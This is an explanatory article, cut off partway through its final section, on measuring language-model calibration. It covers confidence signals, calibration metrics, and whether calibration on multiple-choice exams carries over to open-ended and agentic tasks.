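# Does calibration on multiple-choice questions predict calibration on open-ended and agentic tasks?

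## What is calibration, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. For example, when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. Researchers now apply the same test to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Confidence here means the probability, between 0 and 1, assigned to an answer being right or a task succeeding. Much of what researchers know about the calibration of these models comes from exam questions with fixed options. But people mostly use the models to write free text and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks with software tools. Whether good calibration on the exam questions predicts good calibration in these uses is an open question with several parts.

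Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each at 80% confidence. If 80 of them are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) uses the same example and then states the general condition that, for every p from 0 to 1, a share p of the answers given with confidence p should be right, or in plain notation, P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

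Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that gets half its answers right and assigns 50% confidence to each one is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination, meaning that its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of fifteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of answers right, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the best calibration score.

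### How to read a reliability diagram

The standard plot of calibration is the reliability diagram. To draw one, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), then plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. For example, if answers with an average confidence of 90% are right 70% of the time, their point sits 20 percentage points below the diagonal.

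Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers in this way. LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, stayed close to the diagonal. A 110-layer network from 2016 was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. If 95 of 100 answers land in the top bin, the rest of the curve is based on only five answers. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) warns that bins with so few answers are noisy, and pairs each diagram with a histogram of the confidences. The problem is common with language models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-assessment, cites a finding that when models give a confidence from 0 to 100, more than 75% of the responses fall on just three values.

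### Four kinds of task, and what counts as right

A multiple-choice question is the cleanest case because the model picks a lettered option and a grader compares the letter with a key. But the format also helps the model in ways that have little to do with knowledge. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and the model only has to weigh a few given candidates against each other. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) concede this about their own good results on such questions in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

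Without answer options, the grader needs a rule for deciding whether an answer matches the reference. For example, a model might answer "Washington" when the reference answer is "George Washington". For the trivia set TriviaQA, Kadavath and colleagues compared text strings. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, accept an answer if it equals a reference answer or if either string contains the other, and they also try a stricter rule that requires an exact match. Changing the rule changes which answers count as correct, so the measured calibration can change even if the model stays the same.

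A long text usually can't be marked simply right or wrong. For example, if a biography makes forty factual claims and thirty-six are true, a confidence of 0.9 in each claim is well calibrated when the claims are graded separately. But if the biography is graded on whether it is free of errors, a confidence of 0.9 looks badly overconfident. Computer code is an exception, because even a long program can be graded as a whole by whether it passes its tests.

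An agentic task is one that a model completes through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or querying a database, with each action depending on the result of the last. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. On SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, the model has to produce a working change to a real codebase. Only the finished change is graded, so one yes-or-no verdict covers dozens of decisions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that grading single steps makes little sense on tasks like these, because several actions may be fine at any step. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), SWE-bench scores an expression of uncertainty the same as a wrong patch, so a model gains nothing by admitting doubt.

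### Five ways to get a confidence out of a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can stop just before the answer letter and read the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The highest is the option probability of the model's answer. Kadavath and colleagues thought it crucial to show the model the options first, because otherwise the probability of a single answer is spread over all its paraphrases.

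For an open-ended answer, the nearest equivalent is the probability of the answer's own tokens. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes the conventional method, which multiplies the token probabilities together, so an answer of ten tokens at 0.95 each scores about 0.60. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean instead, which corrects for length, and the same answer scores 0.95. It is unclear why either score should be the probability that the answer is right. The score is also unstable. Kim and Kang held the answers of five models fixed and changed only the text before them, and the average score went from .149 to .732.

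Kadavath and colleagues measured confidence in a free answer by turning it back into a multiple-choice question. The model first writes an answer, which can be a name or a page of code. They then prompt it with the question and this proposed answer, and have it choose between (A) True and (B) False. The probability it assigns to "True" is its confidence, which they call P(True).

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions, prompts the model for an answer together with a confidence from 0% to 100%. This is called stated confidence, and it has the advantage of requiring no access to the model's internals. But it isn't a direct report of the token probabilities, which explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026). Stated confidence also depends on the prompt's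 wording, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes most benchmarks for using only one.

Sampled-answer confidence measures how consistently a model answers the same question, without using what the model writes about its own confidence. If a researcher asks a question twenty times, with some randomness switched on, and fifteen of the answers mean the same thing, the confidence is 0.75. Multiple-choice answers can be compared by counting letters, but a person or another model first has to group free answers by meaning. For an agent, each sample is a complete attempt at the task, and Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, call the cost prohibitive. The coding attempts in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran for up to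 about 15 minutes each, so twenty samples of one task could take five hours to run.

The remaining method is a probe, a small classifier that predicts success from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each token). In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using activations from before the model had written any tokens. The probes predicted which answers would be right, including on other sets of knowledge questions. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained probes for agents on database and programming tasks. One of these probes averages the activations at each action and predicts whether the whole attempt will succeed. Using a probe requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most leading commercial models. Training one also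 requires cases with known outcomes. Mammen and colleagues use such cases to convert the probe's score into a probability as well, so a probe's good calibration is partly due to how it was fitted.

| | Multiple choice | Short free answer | Long text | Agentic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | Yes | No; token probability of the answer instead | No; token probability, less informative with length | No; token probability over all steps, where the provider exposes it |
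| P(True) | Yes | Yes | Yes, per claim or for the whole | Yes, for the finished result |
| Stated confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sampled-answer confidence | Yes, by counting letters | Yes, after grouping paraphrases | Possible claim by claim | Rarely affordable |
| Probe | With weights and known outcomes | Same | Same | Same |

Comparisons between published results on exams and on agents therefore often change both the task and the confidence signal. Kadavath and colleagues read option probabilities, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked coding agents for a percentage. If the agents look worse calibrated, the cause may be the task or the signal. Kim and Kang found that, for identical answers, the calibration errors of stated and token confidence differed by .304 on average, and that reading the token confidence under another prompt changed this difference by .287, almost as much as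 the difference itself.

Stated confidence is the only one of the five that researchers can collect in all four settings from almost any model, so a clean test of transfer will probably have to rely on it. But Oh and colleagues also warn that an agent's stated confidence inflates as the record of its work grows longer.

### Before, during and after the attempt

What a confidence estimate measures also depends on when the model gives it. Before an attempt, the model has only the task to go on, so it estimates its own ability. Kadavath and colleagues call this P(IK), for "I know", and trained models to predict it from the question alone. After an attempt, the model can inspect an answer or a patch and estimate whether it is correct. P(True) is always of this second kind. The distinction hardly applies to option probability, since the answer and the confidence come out of the same step.

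An agent takes many steps to complete a task, so its confidence can also be measured along the way. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the agent for a new estimate of its chance of success after every tool call, which meant each time it ran a command or opened a file. Kaddour and colleagues asked after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. The correct estimate changes during the attempt. If an agent starts with decent prospects but misreads the bug, it should then report a lower estimate. Hathidara defines the target as the probability of final success given everything that has happened so far.

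In one example from Kaddour and colleagues, the estimated chance that a bug fix would succeed was 72% before any code existed, 78% midway and 92% on review of the finished patch, which then failed. Anyone who reports an agent's confidence therefore has to specify when it was measured. Getting an estimate from before the work begins also takes some care. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for their short coding tasks because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the whole task in its reasoning before giving its "advance" estimate.

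### Three things that "predict" could mean

Even if the signal and the moment are the same for exam questions and agentic tasks, the claim that calibration on the first predicts calibration on the second can mean three things.

The claim that calibration transfers can mean that the size of the error stays about the same across tasks. If a model's confidence is 5 percentage points above its success rate on exam questions, a user would expect it to be about 5 points above on agentic tasks.

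Transfer can mean that models keep their order, so that whichever model is better calibrated on exams is also better calibrated as an agent. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of such rankings even within one kind of task. Suppose two models attach confidence 1.0 to every answer, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their calibration errors are 10 and 40 percentage points, so the first looks far better calibrated even though both express confidence in exactly the same way. When Yang and colleagues compared models under matched outcomes, for instance only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, the order often reversed. A calibration ranking that carries over from exams to agentic tasks may therefore only reflect a ranking of ability that carries over.

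Transfer can also be a claim about corrections. Recalibration means adjusting confidence with a formula fitted on cases whose outcomes are known, such as treating a stated 90% as 70%. The hope is that a formula fitted on cheap exam questions also works on expensive agentic tasks. An experiment in *TRACE* (2026), which estimates correctness from the record of a model's token choices, suggests that this can partly work. Fitted on three tasks and applied to a fourth, the method still ranked right answers above wrong ones competitively, but its probabilities got worse where the new task had a very different success rate.

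Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Three models might be overconfident by 2, 5 and 8 points on exams and by 32, 35 and 38 points as agents. Their order carries over, but each model's overconfidence is 30 points higher as an agent. Similarly, a single model might be right half the time when it states 50% and 70% of the time when it states 90%, on both exams and agentic tasks. If it states 90% on a fifth of the exam questions and four fifths of the agentic tasks, and 50% on the rest, its average error is 4 points on exams and 16 on agentic tasks. The size of the error does not carry over, but reading 90% as 70% corrects it in both settings. Liu and colleagues found only early evidence on whether a model's self-assessment is one general ability or a set of separate ones, and it pointed to differences between subject areas.

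The distinction matters in practice when confidence determines whether an agent acts or asks a person. The flight-booking agent that Oh and colleagues describe must either finalise a reservation or ask the customer about dates or budget. Kaddour and colleagues imagine a company that automatically accepts patches with high confidence estimates and sends the rest to human reviewers. If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 9, acting has a positive expected value only when the chance of success is above 0.9. An agent that reports 0.95 when the true rate is 0.70 will act and lose an average of 2 points per task.

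Barkan and colleagues offered models coding contracts that paid a dollar if the model succeeded and cost it a dollar if it failed. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Someone who uses exam results to set the threshold at which such an agent accepts a contract needs either the size of the error or the correction for it to carry over from the exam. Knowing which model ranked first on the exam would not help them set the threshold.

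## Which numbers measure calibration, and can they be compared across tasks?

Researchers usually evaluate a model's confidence with one of four numbers: expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score, AUROC or selective risk. These measure different things and can rank two agents differently, as the invented example below shows.

Two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and each succeeds on 35. Agent A states a confidence of 0.35 every time. Agent B states 0.9 on 50 tasks, of which it completes 30, and 0.7 on the other 50, of which it completes 5. Agent A's confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help anyone predict which tasks it will complete. Agent B is far too confident, but it succeeds six times as often when it states 0.9 as when it states 0.7.

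### Expected calibration error

ECE turns the reliability diagram into a single number. If a bin holds n of the N cases, with average confidence c and success rate a, then, summing over the bins:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

Agent A's cases all fall in one bin, where confidence and success rate are both 0.35, so its ECE is 0. Agent B's cases are split evenly between two bins, with gaps of 0.3 and 0.6, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45.

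ECE doesn't measure discrimination, so a model can get an ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) illustrates this with hypothetical estimators for a model that is right half the time. An estimator that gives 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one has an ECE of 0, but so does one that always gives 0.5. An estimator that gives 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one would let a user separate them perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25, which is worse than that of an estimator that picks numbers at random between 0.25 and 0.75.

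ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model states 0.62 on half its answers and gets 80% of them right, and states 0.68 on the other half and gets 50% right. With ten equal-width bins, both halves land between 0.6 and 0.7, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the halves fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.18. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, a probe's ECE on 842 questions was 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen.

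Small samples raise ECE, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Such a model might attempt 100 tasks, with ten in each of ten bins. In a bin where it states a confidence of 0.5, five tasks should succeed, but the actual number will differ from five by about 1.2 on average. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Over all ten bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for 10,000 tasks.

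Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and measured its ECE on samples of 200 cases with 15 bins. The measured error was consistently well above the true value of zero. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less bias than bins of equal width. The bias can also lead people to choose the wrong recalibration method. For ten real classifiers, the method with the lowest standard ECE was also the best by their closest estimate of the true error only three times. With a less biased version of ECE, which uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from bin to bin, the two matched seven times.

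This alone makes it risky to compare ECE between exams and agentic tasks, since exams often have thousands of questions and agent tests are small. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), for example, used only 26 tasks from the customer-service test τ-bench, running each five times, because the other 24 contained errors.

### The Brier score and its three parts

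The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. Agent A scores 0.35 × 0.65² + 0.65 × 0.35² = 0.2275. Agent B scores 0.39, mostly because of its 20 failures at 0.9 confidence, each with a squared error of 0.81, and its 45 failures at 0.7, each with a squared error of 0.49.

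The Brier score is attractive mainly because a forecaster can't improve its expected score by misreporting. If the true chance of success is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and ECE isn't one. The Brier score ranks the imaginary estimators from *The ACUTE Protocol* sensibly, giving 0 to the perfect one, 0.0625 to the one that states 0.75 and 0.25, 0.25 to the one that always states 0.5, and about 0.27 to the random one.

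In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. If s is the base rate, meaning the overall success rate, then:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σ (n/N)(c − a)², the squared gap between confidence and success rate. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is Σ (n/N)(a − s)², which measures how far the success rates of the bins lie from the base rate. Higher is better.
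- Uncertainty is s(1 − s), which depends only on how often the attempts succeed.

The split is exact when all cases in a bin have the same confidence, as they do here. Both agents have an uncertainty of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Agent A's reliability and resolution terms are both zero. Agent B's resolution of 0.0625 lowers its score, but its reliability term of 0.225 raises it by more.

Anyone who knows these outcomes can easily remove the penalty by replacing Agent B's 0.9 with 0.6 and its 0.7 with 0.1. The reliability term then becomes 0 and the Brier score falls to 0.165, well below Agent A's. No such formula can help Agent A, because it gives every task the same number and would still do so after the replacement.

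### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half.

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

With 35 successes and 65 failures, there are 2,275 success-failure pairs. Agent A ties on every pair, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance. Agent B ranks 1,350 pairs correctly (30 successes at 0.9 against 45 failures at 0.7), ties on 825 and ranks 100 incorrectly, so it scores 0.775.

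How ties are treated matters because language models tend to state the same few round numbers as their confidence. The formula in Rabanser and colleagues' paper counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence than the failure. Taken literally, it would give Agent A a score of 0 and Agent B a score of 0.59.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that rescaling confidences doesn't change AUROC as long as their order stays the same. Agent B's AUROC is therefore 0.775 before and after recalibration, and it would still be 0.775 if the agent had stated 0.999 and 0.998. A user who sees only the AUROC can't tell whether the agent is right 90%, 60% or 5% of the time when it states 0.9.

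### Selective risk

Selective risk is the error rate that remains after a user sets aside the least confident cases. The share of cases kept is the coverage:

selective risk = failures among the cases kept / cases kept

If a user keeps the half of Agent B's tasks with the highest confidence, they keep the 50 at 0.9. Of these, 20 fail, so the selective risk is 40%. Agent A's confidence scores give no basis for choosing, so about 65% of the tasks in any half will fail. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Agent A's curve is flat at 65%. Agent B's stays at 40% up to half coverage, then rises to about 57% at three-quarters coverage and 65% at full coverage. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.

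Selective risk is the easiest of these numbers to connect to a decision, but it mixes the quality of the confidence with the quality of the answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured both on trivia questions, using the probability of the answer's tokens as confidence. When all answers were counted (full coverage), Gemma-2 was the most accurate of four small models, with 62.7% right against 58.4% for Llama-3-Instruct. When only the most confident half were counted (half coverage), Llama-3-Instruct led by 82.8% to 80.1%, because its confidence was better at identifying its right answers.

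### Which agent is more useful?

The last row of this table shows what each agent would earn if it accepted every task on which its confidence is above 0.5, gaining 1 dollar for each success and losing 1 dollar for each failure.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2275 | 0.39 | 0.165 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Selective risk at half coverage | 65% | 40% | 40% |
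| Earnings | 0 | −30 | +10 |

Agent A declines everything and earns nothing. Agent B accepts all 100 tasks and loses 30 dollars. With recalibrated confidence, Agent B accepts only the better 50 and earns 10 dollars. A user who used only the ranking and took the 50 tasks with the highest confidence would also earn 10 dollars. So Agent B is more useful to anyone who can choose by rank or recalibrate its confidence, but Agent A is safer for someone who has to use the stated confidence as it is.

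Researchers disagree about which of these users to have in mind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Cacioli recommends choosing the model with more informative confidence over the one with the lower ECE. The example favours Cacioli when some outcomes are known, since a simple formula can correct poor calibration but not missing discrimination. However, recalibrating an agent on the same tasks used to score it makes its calibration look better than it is.

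### Why raw scores don't compare across tasks

The base rate affects nearly all of these numbers, and it differs widely between exams and harder, more open tasks. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to answer questions and state their confidence. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, GPT-4o was right 91.3% of the time, with an ECE of 3.5 percentage points. On SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers without options, it was right 21.4% of the time, with an ECE of 70.5 points.

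GPT-4o's ECE is low on MedQA and very high on SimpleQA. Assigning 92% confidence to every one of GPT-4o's answers would have produced similar ECEs, 0.7 points on MedQA and 70.6 on SimpleQA. The low ECE on MedQA is therefore weak evidence that the model can assess its own answers. The high ECE on SimpleQA does show a failure, because a well-calibrated model would have been less confident on questions it mostly got wrong.

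The Brier score changes with the success rate even when calibration stays the same. Its uncertainty term, s(1 − s), is 0.09 when the success rate s is 90%, 0.25 when it is 50%, and 0.09 again when it is 10%. A forecaster who always states the base rate would therefore score much worse on a medium exam than on an easy one, then better again on a very hard one. The usual remedy is a skill score, 1 − Brier/(s(1 − s)), which compares the forecaster with someone who always states the base rate. Agent A has a skill of 0, Agent B has −0.71, and the recalibrated Agent B has 0.27.

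AURC depends on the base rate even more strongly. If confidence is unrelated to success, AURC equals the overall error rate. For GPT-4o, that is about 0.09 on MedQA and 0.79 on SimpleQA, and its actual AURCs were 0.05 and 0.76. Even if its confidence had ranked every correct SimpleQA answer above every incorrect one, its AURC there would have been about 0.46, five times what a random ranking would get on MedQA.

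AUROC doesn't change just because successes become rarer, but it does change when answer options make lucky guesses possible. Suppose a model can answer 20 of 100 questions, can only guess on the other 80, and always states its true chance of being right as its confidence. Without options, its confidence is 1 on the 20 questions and 0 on the rest, so its Brier score is 0 and its AUROC is 1. With four options, its confidence on the other 80 is 0.25, and about 20 of those guesses are right. The lucky guesses have the same confidence as the unlucky ones, so AUROC drops to 0.75 and the Brier score rises to 0.15, even though the model's knowledge is the same and its calibration is perfect in both formats.

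Guessing also limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that knows nothing and always states 0.95 is overconfident by 95 percentage points on questions without answer options, but by 70 on questions with four, because a quarter of its guesses are right. Lucky guesses therefore make calibration look better on multiple-choice questions, though they also make discrimination look worse.

A stricter grading rule also changes the base rate of correct answers. When Kim and Kang required an exact match, accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average. The difference in ECE between stated confidence and the token probability read after the bare question changed by .181 on average, while the difference in AUROC changed by only .033.

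Grading errors can still distort measures of discrimination. Cacioli had to withdraw a ranking of models because the automatic grader rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly when the right name was inside a longer sentence. After a correction, Mistral fell from first to third of four in how informative its confidence was about its correctness. A similar problem could easily arise when comparing multiple-choice and free-text answers.

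Some researchers want to remove the effect of skill altogether. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) criticises AUROC as a way to compare models that differ in skill at the task, and favours meta-d′, a statistic from psychology that can be divided by a measure of that skill. But Cacioli argues that meta-d′ is only defined for choices between two alternatives, and a model writing free text makes no such choice. Meta-d′ therefore can't link multiple-choice results to open-ended ones.

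### When the metrics rank models differently

Real models, like Agents A and B, can rank differently depending on the metric. In Wu and colleagues' SimpleQA results, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest ECE (49.0 points, against 52.7 for DeepSeek-R1), but DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest AURC (0.60, against 0.75 for V3.2). The margins of error for the two ECE figures overlap. The gap in AURC is larger, but much of it reflects accuracy, since R1 answered 29.9% of the questions correctly and V3.2 only 17.6%.

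The choice of metric can also change which confidence signal looks best for the same answers. Kim and Kang found that token probabilities read after the bare question had a better average ECE than stated confidence (.309 against .433) but a worse AUROC (.568 against .702). In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, recalibrated stated confidence had the best ECE on 842 questions but the worst Brier score. Agreement among sampled answers had the worst ECE but the best Brier score, because its resolution was twice as high. The stated confidence stayed near the base rate, much like Agent A's.

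Elsewhere, *Clustered Calibration* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between ECE and the Brier score, but only −0.22 between ECE and a measure of discrimination. These findings are compatible because the reliability term dominates the Brier score when models are badly miscalibrated, as Agent B is, so the score tracks ECE. After recalibration that term nearly vanishes, and the ranking depends on resolution.

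A small number of extremely confident mistakes can have little effect on any of these metrics. Llama 3.3 and the medium-sized Mistral model had almost the same ECE on SimpleQA (68.1 and 68.8 points) and almost the same AURC (0.75 and 0.74), but more of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence close to 1. Wu and colleagues propose the Behavioral Alignment Score to expose this difference. It averages the gain or loss from acting on the stated confidence over every possible threshold for action. A right answer scores its confidence p, while a wrong one scores p + ln(1 − p), which is −1.4 at a confidence of 0.9 and −3.6 at 0.99. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer rises only from 0.81 to 0.98 over the same range. Llama's Behavioral Alignment Score was −2.97, much worse than Mistral's −1.26.

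Agents show a similar split, so relying on a single metric is risky for them too. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved in recent models, but discrimination had not improved on GAIA, a test of web research and file handling.

### Matching the comparison to the purpose

Someone who lets an agent act whenever it states at least 0.9 confidence needs to know how often it succeeds in those cases. ECE is a poor guide to this because it averages over all confidence levels and doesn't show whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. An agent that mostly states 0.5 on a set of tasks could have an excellent ECE, but that score would be almost no help in predicting how often it succeeds when it states 0.9.

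A company that can review half of an agent's work should look at selective risk at 50% coverage, measured on tasks like its own. The Brier score is a good start for choosing between two agents for the same tasks if they succeed about equally often, because their scores then have nearly the same uncertainty term. The reliability and resolution terms show whether the worse agent's confidence needs correcting or is simply uninformative.

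The right way to compare exams with agentic tasks depends on what "transfer" means. To test whether the size of the calibration error carries over, a researcher can compare success rates at the same stated confidence, such as 0.9, and report the base rates alongside. To test whether models keep their order, the researcher can rank them in each setting by AUROC or skill score, compare the two rankings, and check whether accuracy alone would have predicted them. To test whether a correction carries over, the researcher can fit it on exam questions and see whether it lowers the Brier score on the agentic tasks. The Brier score's uncertainty term is the same before and after the correction because both scores come from the same set of tasks.

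Few developers publish calibration data. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of accuracy and safety results but no calibration scores.

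## Why are language models often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, for example by rewarding replies that human raters prefer or answers that a program can check. Most of the good calibration results on multiple-choice questions come from base models, probably because of how pretraining penalises wrong probabilities. Post-training usually makes the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options too extreme.

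### What researchers found in base models

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). They used every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench (a large, varied collection), along with MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

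The largest model's option probabilities closely matched how often the options were right, even on LogiQA, which was hard for it. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples. But accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks.

These results depended heavily on the format. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the text of an option instead of its letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. The largest model chose that option too rarely, and even twenty solved examples didn't help. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions may therefore not transfer to open questions, which also require the model to judge whether an answer is actually right. The largest model did better when asked whether a single proposed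 answer was true or false, and was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) suggest why solved examples improve calibration. They tested Llama base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven datasets. Without examples, the models often gave little probability to any answer letter, because they tended to begin their replies differently. Suppose a model has only a 50% chance of answering with a letter, but chooses B 80% of the time when it does. The raw probability of B is then 0.4, and the model looks underconfident. Five solved examples made the expected format clear, and the calibration error fell.

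### What post-training changes

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU. The probabilities that the base model gave to answer options generally matched how often those options were right, while the post-trained model's probabilities matched significantly less well. A difference in accuracy doesn't explain this, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that the comparison covers only a multiple-choice test, not the calibration of text the model generates.

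He and colleagues found the same pattern in open models. Every post-trained model they tested had a higher ECE than its base model, whatever its size. They also followed two models through the stages of post-training. Mistral 7B's confidence stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. It then rose sharply during direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. A Llama model's confidence rose in both stages.

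A small experiment by the same group suggests that post-training harms calibration when it changes which answers a model chooses, rather than just the format of its replies. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the simple task of picking the option that matched a given word. The model's calibration on MMLU stayed close to the base model's when training changed only the reply format, but it became overconfident when training changed which letter it chose, and DPO had the strongest effect. The overconfidence transferred to MMLU even though the task taught the model nothing about MMLU's subjects.

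Post-training also affects how strongly a model reacts to evidence. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models from six families on two-way judgements about texts, after telling them how common each answer was. The base models adjusted their log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) in the right direction, but only by 6 to 51% of the correct amount. After post-training, five of the six families adjusted by more than the correct amount. So base models can also react to evidence by the wrong amount, at least on a task like this. The comparison is less certain for base models because they gave only about half of their probability to the two answer words.

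Chat training may also make a model's confidence depend more on how a question or answer is presented. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base version to paraphrases of a question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user supplies it.

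### How much of the damage can a correction undo?

The usual correction is to change the temperature. A model computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature T above 1 before converting them makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options and T = 2.5, for example, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.83.

Kadavath and colleagues tried adjusting the temperature (T) of an assistant they had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people are likely to prefer. The probabilities it assigned to the answer options looked badly miscalibrated, but setting T = 2.5 largely fixed them on three different test sets. This suggests that a correction can transfer, at least from one multiple-choice test to another.

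However, He and colleagues found that the best temperature can differ greatly between tasks. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, they had the most success when they chose a separate temperature for each task, using five examples, to bring the chat model's probabilities as close as possible to its base model's. This was the only method they tried that improved calibration on every task. It works only if the base model is available and well calibrated.

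Calibration errors can be large before correction. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) covers six open models, including the post-trained Qwen3-32B, on tasks with twenty options. The ECE of their raw option probabilities ranged from 0.185 to 0.293. Corrections that included averaging over rotated option orders and fitting a temperature lowered the range to between 0.052 and 0.098. They also increased the share of Phi-4-mini's answers that a user could accept, starting with the most confident, before the error rate passed 5%, from 1.7% to 48%.

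### Why predicting text leads to calibration

During pretraining, the model's penalty for each token of the training text, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, but 4.6 when p is 0.01.

Suppose the training text contains many two-option questions followed by the letter of the right answer. On some group of these questions, the model gives its preferred letter a probability of 0.7, but that letter is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

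−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696.

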